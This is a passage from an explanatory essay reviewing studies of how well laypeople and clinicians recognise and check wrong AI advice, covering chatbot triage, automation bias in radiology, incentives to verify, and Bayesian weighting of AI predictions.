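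The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three they used. No published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, so it is not known whether the gap has narrowed. A randomized trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, could help answer this. It compared how well laypeople diagnose common diseases and judge their urgency with a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. The registry lists the trial as completed, but its results do not seem to be public yet.

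A model's high exam scores don't show that non-experts can use its advice well. Bean and colleagues tested their three models on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients are not a good substitute for people either. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones did. Their scores on a scenario also didn't predict how well people would name conditions in it, and only weakly predicted how well people would choose an action.

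A newer model might still make up for a poor question by guessing what the user left out or by putting the most important suggestion first. But it has no information about a symptom the user hasn't mentioned unless it asks.

### Assistants that ask questions

Doctors do not expect patients to know which facts matter, so they take a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite that study and ask whether current AI assistants also take a history. On July 28, 2026, they ran four short scripts on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each script opened with a vague, harmless-sounding message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", and revealed the danger later. In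 that example, the person vomiting had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be life-threatening.

In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In 8 of the 12, the first reply contained at least three questions relevant to how urgent the case was. But the questions often came in the same message as the advice, and a sick person might read the advice and stop there. In the vomiting case, none of the first replies included a question about chronic illness or regular medicines. The opening message "chest hurt" got a much better response, with warnings and questions from all three models, apparently because it sounded alarming.

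When the researchers added a general instruction to ask the most important questions before advising, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice. Even then, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medicines at the start of the vomiting case, so the instruction changed when the models asked questions but did not ensure that they asked the right ones. With four chosen cases, one run of each and no real patients, the study shows that the problem still occurs but not how common it is.

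A test that keeps an assistant from asking questions can also make it look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, understated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies in their test. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test forced the model to pick one of four options and kept it from asking for clarification. People do not use chatbots that way. But allowing the assistant to ask questions helps users only if it asks good ones and users answer them.

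The strongest evidence that an AI's questions help comes from people with real complaints. For *SymptomAI* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five AI agents that discussed their symptoms and proposed diagnoses. The agents that conducted a full interview before diagnosing were substantially more accurate than those that let the user lead, judged against the diagnoses that 1,228 of the users later reported from a clinician. This result is relevant to the first drop in the Oxford trial, where the chatbot never received the relevant facts, but not to the second, because the *SymptomAI* researchers scored the AI's diagnoses rather than what users understood or did.

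Experiments with simulated cases suggest that most of the benefit comes from having the AI ask questions at all, rather than from how it chooses them. *MedClarify* (2026) hid the clinical details of exam-style cases so that the AI had to ask for them. A system that chose its questions to separate the likely diagnoses was 26.9 percentage points more accurate than a model that answered at once, but only 5.7 points more accurate than one that asked questions without such a method. Asking more questions does not always lead to better diagnoses, though. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) gave language models and resident physicians the same 60 difficult cases with the same simulated patient. The models averaged 16 correct diagnoses and took about 12 turns per case, while the physicians got 29 right in about 7.

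People seem willing to answer an AI's questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that participants valued an AI that asked for context, even if this delayed the answer by several turns, and rated it as more helpful than an ordinary chatbot. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a more structured version of this approach with 802 American adults who were about to see a doctor. One group used a plain chatbot, and the rest used an agent, built on the same model, that gathered facts about the case and helped write a list of questions for the doctor.

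Clinicians who did not know about the study's design judged 67.2% of the agent's sessions comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the plain chatbot's. Among patients, 81.4% of those who used the agent felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1% of those who used the chatbot. About four in ten conversations in each group ended before the preparation was complete, so the agent's questions do not appear to have made people quit more often. Google built the agent and ran the study, which did not measure whether patients got better care. But the agent partly avoids the verification objection, because patients take the questions to a doctor instead of acting on the AI's answer alone.

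### Whether readers can tell good answers from bad

If lay readers could recognise a good answer, their satisfaction would be a rough guide to its quality. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same sessions. They conclude that the two groups judge different aspects of the conversation, which is plausible, since patients rated how prepared they felt and clinicians rated the content. The study was also limited in its ability to detect a correlation. The researchers tested for one above 0.3, so they could have missed a weaker one, and the clinicians rated most sessions highly on safety, which left little variation to compare with patients' ratings.

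Shekar and colleagues (2025) tested lay judgement more directly in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. They showed 300 non-experts answers to medical questions, some by doctors and some by a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers by accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers above the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. Their ratings may have partly reflected accuracy, but many still said they would follow the inaccurate answers.

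Schneiders and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments with 288 laypeople. Participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, although in the third experiment people distinguished the two kinds of text more often than chance. Being able to recognise an AI's style does not mean being able to recognise its errors. Whether participants were wrong to prefer the AI's advice depends on whose advice was better, which their willingness to act on it does not show.

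### Deciding to look something up

A reader who cannot judge an answer by reading it can still compare it with another source. In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) divide this process into suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it, and letting the result affect the decision. A person can fail at any step, for example by suspecting an error and using the answer anyway. Researchers mostly measure the final decision. Of the 18 studies in the review's table, six examine checking and only two examine suspicion.

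In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tracked whether and how people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with the chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Many still accepted wrong answers. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and much less on the particular answer.

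If people check out of habit, they are about as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one, so checking can improve their accuracy only through what they find. In this experiment, people who consulted a second AI were more accurate than others, but people who used ordinary web search were not. The benefit of a second AI may not carry over to everyday use. The researchers had planted the chatbot's errors, so a second AI had no particular reason to repeat them, whereas two AI systems in ordinary use may well share a mistake. People also chose whether to search, so those who consulted a second AI may have differed in other ways.

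The half of the participants whose chatbot had a warm, friendly style also agreed with its wrong answers more often than the half whose chatbot was neutral. Warmth is not evidence that an answer is true, and neither is the confident tone that impressed a participant in the Oxford trial.

Yazan and colleagues also describe earlier research in which searching had mixed effects. When Kim and colleagues gave people medical questions and an AI, those who also searched the web agreed with it less blindly and answered more accurately. But overall, people with the AI did worse than people without it. In five experiments on false news, Aslett and colleagues found that searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. Someone who searches for the exact claim they doubt may find mainly pages that repeat it.

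Experts also skip checks that they know how to do. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filings with citations that an AI had invented. Lawyers know how to look up a case, and the courts treated these filings as failures of professional verification and did not accept the AI's error as an excuse. So someone who acts on a false answer may have known how to catch the error but not checked, whereas the verification objection assumes that they lacked the knowledge.

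The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions on filings with citations invented by AI, both by lawyers and by people representing themselves. It shows that the problem keeps recurring, but it includes only the failures that a court noticed. Nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI, or how many invented citations they removed before filing. The number of cases in each group also can't show whether lawyers check more carefully than people without legal training, because nobody knows how often each group uses AI or how often a court or an opponent catches the resulting mistakes.

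## Noticing that the AI is wrong

Anyone who doubts a court citation can look it up, but a radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a scan often has only their own reading to compare it with. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's advice too much weight, suggest that even specialists find it hard to weigh their own judgment against a machine's.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the AI missed

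Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by ordering a biopsy because the AI marked a harmless spot. In an error of omission, a person misses something, such as a tumour, because the AI did not flag it.

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both kinds to attention in a 2010 review of research on automation. People with several things to do shift their attention away from whatever seems to be running well, including a machine that has been right for a long time. They check the underlying evidence less often, and each uneventful stretch gives them a reason to check even less. Some people look at the evidence and still don't register that it contradicts the machine. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices show the bias, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

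An eye-tracking experiment on breast screening fits this account. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that ten mammogram readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers also looked less often and for less time when the AI had missed a cancer. The size of the drop is uncertain because the group was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

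Telling people to check the AI's suggestions does not prevent errors of omission, because when the AI misses something, there is no suggestion to check. The reader would have to search the whole image as if the AI were not there, which uses up the time the AI was supposed to save.

### Radiologists with a simulated adviser

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment on errors of commission. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI but which the researchers had made up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

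Inexperienced radiologists chose the right mammogram category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced group. That group had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

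Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right, so a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy could easily overlook the value of experience. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases and the radiologists otherwise behaved as they did in the experiment, the inexperienced group would be right about 77% of the time and the most experienced group about 80%. Yet in the cases where the AI was wrong, the most experienced group would be more than twice as likely to be right.

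The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can sway even very experienced radiologists, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in a clinic. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The radiologists also received a suggestion with every mammogram, so the 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the trust those suggestions created.

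*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 20 scans, once with AI and once without. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 23.3% of readings, compared with 63.3% when they read the same scans alone. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% alone to 46.7% with the AI, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but the less experienced groups showed larger drops, as in the mammography experiment.

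### Doctors who had training in AI

People might resist wrong advice better if they knew how AI systems fail. Qazi and colleagues studied doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial later published in *NEJM AI*. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on language models that included this skill. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

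About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes a score that gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

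These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If those errors did not harm performance on the other three, the adjusted loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

Twenty hours of AI training did not make these doctors immune to wrong AI advice, but the trial cannot show whether the training helped, because all of them had it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the doctors who received some wrong advice may have done better or worse than they would have alone. With 22 physicians in each group, a comparison by years of experience would be unreliable. The same team has since tested warnings in a trial of 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

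Wrong advice from people can do similar damage. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label.

### What right and wrong advice do at different skill levels

How well non-experts can verify advice matters, but they may also gain more than experts when the advice is right. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured both in 623 members of the public. Each participant judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI judged 10 of the 12 correctly, and its help raised participants' average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%.

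Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence level, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model. With the explanation, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points on photographs the AI judged correctly and fell by 21.1 points on those it judged incorrectly. With only the prediction and confidence level, the gain was 8.6 points and the loss was 14.6.

These figures can be turned into a break-even point. If the AI is right with probability p, the written advice helps on average when

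p × 13.4 > (1 − p) × 21.1

which requires p to be above about 61%. For the bare prediction, the threshold is about 63%. The explanations therefore increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice but barely changed how accurate the AI had to be. At 83% it was well above either threshold. Participants still finished about 7 points below the AI itself, so they would have done better by copying it, even though they followed some of its errors.

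Xu and colleagues also found that people who deferred to the AI had lower unaided accuracy, 65.8% compared with 72.5%. They counted people as deferring if they misjudged both of the photographs that the AI got wrong. But this includes people who would have misjudged both photographs without the AI, and those people are likely to have lower unaided scores. Part of the link between deference and low skill therefore comes from how the study defined deference.

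In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a much harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. AI help raised the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice hardly lowered it. This is weak evidence that the physicians were resilient, as Xu and colleagues call them, because their unaided accuracy was only 11.5% and they had few right answers to lose. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that experience helps, because the students were more likely than the physicians to defer to the AI.

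Xu says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a non-expert may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. This would explain why physicians, too, became more deferential when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgement, as Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports.

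*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 radiology residents at different stages of training. The residents read written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one of them. Case difficulty therefore cannot explain the difference in results between sound and misleading advice. The study again had no group without AI.

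Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was misleading. For cancers, the figures were 92% and 48%. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, were right 90.7% of the time with a sound estimate and 89.3% with a misleading one, across all cases.

The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents' median rating was 5 for sound estimates and 1 for misleading ones, while the early-stage residents' medians were 4 and 3. The early-stage residents had some sense that the misleading estimates were worse, but they still followed many of them. Their suspicion might have been useful if they could have passed the case to a senior colleague.

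*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a still smaller experiment, found the same pattern among clinicians judging from children's records whether autism was likely. Each of the 21 clinicians judged two cases with AI support and two without. When the AI was wrong, trainees were never right, whereas fully trained clinicians were right two-thirds of the time. These figures come from a handful of decisions, because no clinician saw more than one wrong suggestion.

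| Share of answers that were right | Less trained, AI right | Less trained, AI wrong | More trained, AI right | More trained, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 79.7% | 19.8% | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, written breast-imaging cases | 77.3% | 45.3% | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Leroy and colleagues, autism records | 68.8% | 0% | 56.3% | 66.7% |

In all three experiments, wrong advice was associated with a larger drop in performance among less-trained participants. The evidence on who gains more from AI overall is less consistent. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, lists nine studies in which experts and non-experts improved about equally, six in which non-experts improved more, and two in which experts improved more.

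The results partly support the verification objection, because people with more domain knowledge usually recognised more errors. But a few years of relevant training seem to have made a large difference among the residents, while the experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still followed many wrong suggestions. Protection against wrong advice therefore probably depends on how well a person's experience fits the task and how hard the errors are to see, as well as on seniority.

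### Why people who can check often do not

People miss some wrong answers that they could have caught because they never check them. Checking takes time and mental effort, and it usually confirms what the AI said. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people deferred more as an AI's output became harder to verify. Past accuracy also discourages checking. If the last 200 answers were right, it is reasonable to expect the next one to be right and to spend the time on something else.

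In a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications. Some worked with a high-quality AI, some with a lower-quality one and some with none. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time on the applications and were more likely to simply select the candidate the AI recommended. The result came mainly from more experienced recruiters, which seems to conflict with the medical experiments, where experience protected people. But experience can protect people only if they use it, and an experienced recruiter who stops reading applications leaves more skill unused than a novice does.

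Bastani and Cachon's model, mentioned earlier, treats the same problem as one of pay. Wharton describes the AI systems they have in mind as failing rarely but unpredictably, so that the worker cannot save effort by checking only the suspicious cases. Yin and colleagues set out a version in which the final result is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the worker fails to detect it. If the AI is wrong with probability p and a check catches a share q of its errors, checking raises the chance of a correct result by p × q. A worker who gets a bonus B for each correct result, and for whom a check costs c in time and effort, gains from checking only if

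p × q × B > c

Suppose a clerk reviews insurance claims that an AI has processed and earns a bonus for each claim that ends up correct. Checking a claim takes four minutes, which the clerk values at $2, and catches 60% of errors. If the AI is wrong on 10% of claims, checking raises the clerk's chance of earning the bonus by 6 percentage points, so the bonus has to exceed about $33 per claim to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong on 1%, a clerk who never checks still earns the bonus on 99 claims out of 100. Checking raises that chance by only 0.6 points, so the bonus has to exceed about $333.

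Checking may be worthwhile for the employer. If an error costs $1,000, checking a claim from the better AI saves $6 on average and takes $2 worth of the clerk's time. But no employer will pay a bonus of $333 per claim to save $6. A fine of $333 for each error that gets through would create the same incentive and cost the employer much less, but few clerks would accept a job on those terms.

Real workers may also check the AI's advice because of professional pride or fear of a lawsuit, and an employer can sometimes see whether they opened the file. The model leaves out these factors, as well as false alarms. Still, it explains how a sensible person can stop checking without overestimating the AI.

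Experiments on pay can help separate a lack of effort from a lack of knowledge. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a new incentive scheme, tested with 180 people, significantly reduced overreliance, but warns that badly designed incentives can backfire. Changing people's pay doesn't give them domain knowledge, so at least some of the overreliance must have come from how they used the knowledge they already had. Non-experts need something other than financial incentives to reduce the rest.

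### Whether planted errors exaggerate the danger

In many of these experiments, researchers planted errors far more often than a good AI would make them. Critics can fairly object that this exaggerates the danger. An AI that is wrong in 1 of 100 cases and misleads its user every time it is wrong causes one mistake. An AI that is wrong in 30 of 100 cases and misleads its user half of those times causes 15. The total number of mistakes in an experiment with frequent errors is therefore a poor guide to how many a more accurate AI would cause.

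Frequent errors may also bias the results in the other direction. On Parasuraman and Manzey's account, people who often encounter errors should stay more alert than people who rarely do. If so, experiments with many planted errors understate the share of errors people would miss in ordinary work, though they overstate how many errors people would encounter.

Planted errors may also occur in different cases from an AI's natural errors. A researcher can plant a wrong answer in an easy case that a doctor would probably have got right alone, whereas a real AI's mistakes may occur more often in cases that doctors also find hard. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant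 and some without. In the consultations without it, the assistant still produced diagnoses, but the doctor could not see them.

When the assistant's diagnosis was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. Counting every shared error as automation bias would therefore greatly overstate the AI's influence. The remaining 17-point difference was not statistically significant. The assistant also increased how often doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three, from 62.3% to 74.6%. The cases were deliberately difficult, and some of the authors work for the company that makes the assistant.

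In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how 46 physicians in dermatology handled a language model's own errors. The physicians first answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the model's answer with passages from medical sources and could change their own. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

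The paper's counts imply that the model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians' first answers were already wrong in 44 of those 92 (48%), compared with 27% when the model was right. The model's errors were natural, not planted, and tended to fall on harder questions, so the physicians had fewer right answers to lose. When they started with the right answer and the model was wrong, they gave up their answer in 17 of 48 cases. That is a substantial rate for trained doctors, but these cases were rare enough that the model's help easily outweighed the harm. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), another study without a simulated adviser, specialists also adopted some of the AI's errors, but every one of them still gained overall.

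Whether physicians caught the model's errors depended largely on the sources it cited. Each physician judged whether the cited passages supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong, physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a passage supported the wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting passages at random, so some physicians may have found a passage convincing because they already leaned towards the model's answer. Relying on the passages was sensible in general, since the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the others.

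## Weighing AI advice against one's own knowledge

Someone who disagrees with an AI can combine its answer with their own. If a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 20% and the AI puts it at 70%, both estimates may rest on real evidence, and the doctor has to decide how far to move toward the AI's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this step in the radiology experiment mentioned earlier, in which seeing an AI's predictions did not make doctors more accurate on average. The paper attributes this to two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own.

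### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, assessed chest X-rays of 324 past patients. Along with each X-ray, they saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, depending on the experimental condition. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an academic system from 2019 that gives a probability for each possible finding on a list. It used only the X-ray, so the history was contextual information, meaning facts about the case that the person has and the AI lacks.

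The main analysis covers airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest. For each of these two findings, the radiologists gave the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

The researchers used three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier ones. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The first design compares averages without the risk that memory affects the result. The other two show how each radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed.

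Most findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, so the experiment measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five chest specialists with at least ten years' experience. These specialists read every case with the patient's history, and a finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. The AI ranked above 78% of the participating radiologists by this standard, but above only 43% to 48% of them when the standard was their own consensus. The researchers report that their findings about the effect of the AI's advice hold under several alternative standards.

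Seeing the AI's predictions moved radiologists' probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the panel's verdict. The radiologists also took about 4% longer per patient when they had the predictions. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced the average distance between their estimates and the panel's verdict by 4%, a small but statistically significant gain.

Average accuracy stayed flat because the AI's predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists became more accurate when they saw a prediction below 20% and less accurate when they saw one in the middle of the range. The advice also improved accuracy among radiologists who were unsure and reduced it among those who were already confident, and usually right, that a finding was absent. The AI gave too few predictions above 80% to measure their effect.

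This pattern is puzzling because careful reasoners can always disregard extra information, so it should not make them worse on average. Distrust does not explain it, as only 16% of those surveyed thought the AI was inaccurate. Lack of effort does not seem to explain it either, because offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

### How far to move

To find what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability on new evidence. The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The strength of the AI's evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the AI is to give that prediction when the finding is present than when it is absent. The correct new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. In logarithms, multiplication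 becomes addition, and the researchers' model allows people to give each part the wrong weight:

log posterior odds = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from one's own information)

Someone who updates correctly gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own odds (d = 1). A person shows automation neglect if b is smaller than d, and automation bias if b is larger. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. With those weights, a radiologist treats 8-to-1 evidence from the AI as if it were only 1.7 to 1, and their own odds of 4 to 1 against as 3.4 to 1 against.

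Radiologists underweighted the AI and also made a second mistake, signal dependence neglect, which means treating the AI's opinion and one's own as independent evidence when both rest partly on the same information. If a radiologist has noticed a shadow on an X-ray and the AI's prediction is high because of the same shadow, the prediction adds little. The correct likelihood ratio measures what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. In the best-fitting model, radiologists instead used the ratio that would be right for someone who had not seen the X-ray.

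Suppose a radiologist's own probability is 20% (odds of 0.25) and the AI's prediction, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 8. If the AI's evidence is entirely new, the correct odds are 0.25 × 8 = 2, a probability of 67%. The radiologist in the model multiplies 1.7 by 1/3.4, gets odds of about 0.5 and says 34%, which is much too low. If instead most of the AI's evidence is the shadow the radiologist has already seen, it might add a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The correct odds are then 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, or 23%, so the radiologist's answer, which is still 34%, is too high.

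| Own probability 20%, AI's apparent likelihood ratio 8 | AI's evidence is all new (true ratio 8) | AI's evidence mostly overlaps (true ratio 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 67% | 23% |
| Underweights the AI but allows for overlap (b = 0.26, d = 1) | 30% | 21% |
| Underweights the AI and ignores overlap (b = 0.26, d = 0.88) | 34% | 34% |

These differences matter when they change the patient's care. The researchers estimated from radiologists' choices that the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. A radiologist with those priorities should recommend follow-up whenever the probability is above one third, so they would not recommend it at 20% but just would at 34%. If the AI's evidence is new, the advice has corrected a mistake. If it mostly overlaps with what the radiologist already knew, the correct probability is 23%, and the advice has turned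 a right decision into a wrong one.

The middle row of the table shows why underweighting the AI's advice could not, by itself, leave a person worse off than without the AI. Someone who makes only this mistake moves their estimate in the right direction but not far enough. If that smaller move changes their decision, the full move would have changed it too, so they switch only to the decision that all the evidence supports. They still lose some of the benefit, as when the radiologist stops at 30% and does not recommend follow-up.

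The proof requires d, the weight radiologists give their own evidence, to be exactly 1. At the estimated 0.88, they discount that evidence slightly, so an opinion of 20% drifts to 23% even if the AI adds nothing. This effect is small, though it could tip a borderline decision. When the researchers fitted a model that allowed for underweighting but not for ignored overlap, it predicted that the AI would help across the whole range of the AI's predictions. Only the model that included both mistakes reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions.

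Ignoring overlap can even make a person change their estimate in the wrong direction. The panel found a given abnormality in about 15% of cases, so an AI prediction of 30% looks like evidence that it is present. A radiologist who has seen a worrying shadow might put the probability at 60%. If the AI usually scores X-rays that look this worrying much higher than 30%, its prediction is a reason for doubt. The radiologist should then lower their estimate, but one who ignores the overlap and uses the estimated weights would raise it to about 64%.

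Agarwal and colleagues estimate how AI predictions would affect a person who ignores the overlap between the AI's information and their own. In 22.5% of readings, the prediction would move that person in the wrong direction, and seeing it raised the radiologists' average error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1%, it would move the person in the right direction with no risk of overshooting, and the radiologists' error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4%, it would move the person in the right direction but might overshoot, and error rose by 3.2 points. Weighted by frequency, these effects almost cancel out.

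The estimates, which come from the 68 radiologists in the second and third designs, are indirect because nobody can observe what a radiologist saw in an X-ray. The researchers assume that the probabilities the radiologist gave without the AI capture it. The low value of b may also be partly sensible. A radiologist who knows that the AI often repeats what they have already seen might discount all its predictions. That would limit double counting but also underuse the AI's evidence when it is new. In the two models that allowed for overlap, b was still far below d, although those models fitted the data much less well.

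### Whether the result is typical

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

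The radiologists fit the second half of that pattern, since even with the AI's advice they were less accurate than the AI alone, which was better than most of them. Unusually, they also did no better than when they worked without it. For non-experts, who will often be weaker than the AI, the pooled results suggest that advice usually helps, but that following it selectively is usually less accurate than always following it. The losses were in decision tasks. Results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text, but few of the experiments tested these. The analysis covers work published up to mid-2023, so it includes very little about current language models.

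More recent medical evidence is less uniform. In a 2026 review that selects studies without pooling their results, Sánchez finds that AI improved doctors' performance in randomized trials of detection. In one trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible growths during the colonoscopy, compared with 40.4% without the software. In the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis that met the review's criteria, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

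One plausible reason for the difference is the form of the advice. A mark on the screen shows the doctor where to look, and the doctor can then judge the spot directly and hardly has to weigh the advice itself. The radiologists who used CheXpert got a percentage, which gave them nothing further to examine, so they had to guess how much of it they already knew.

### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

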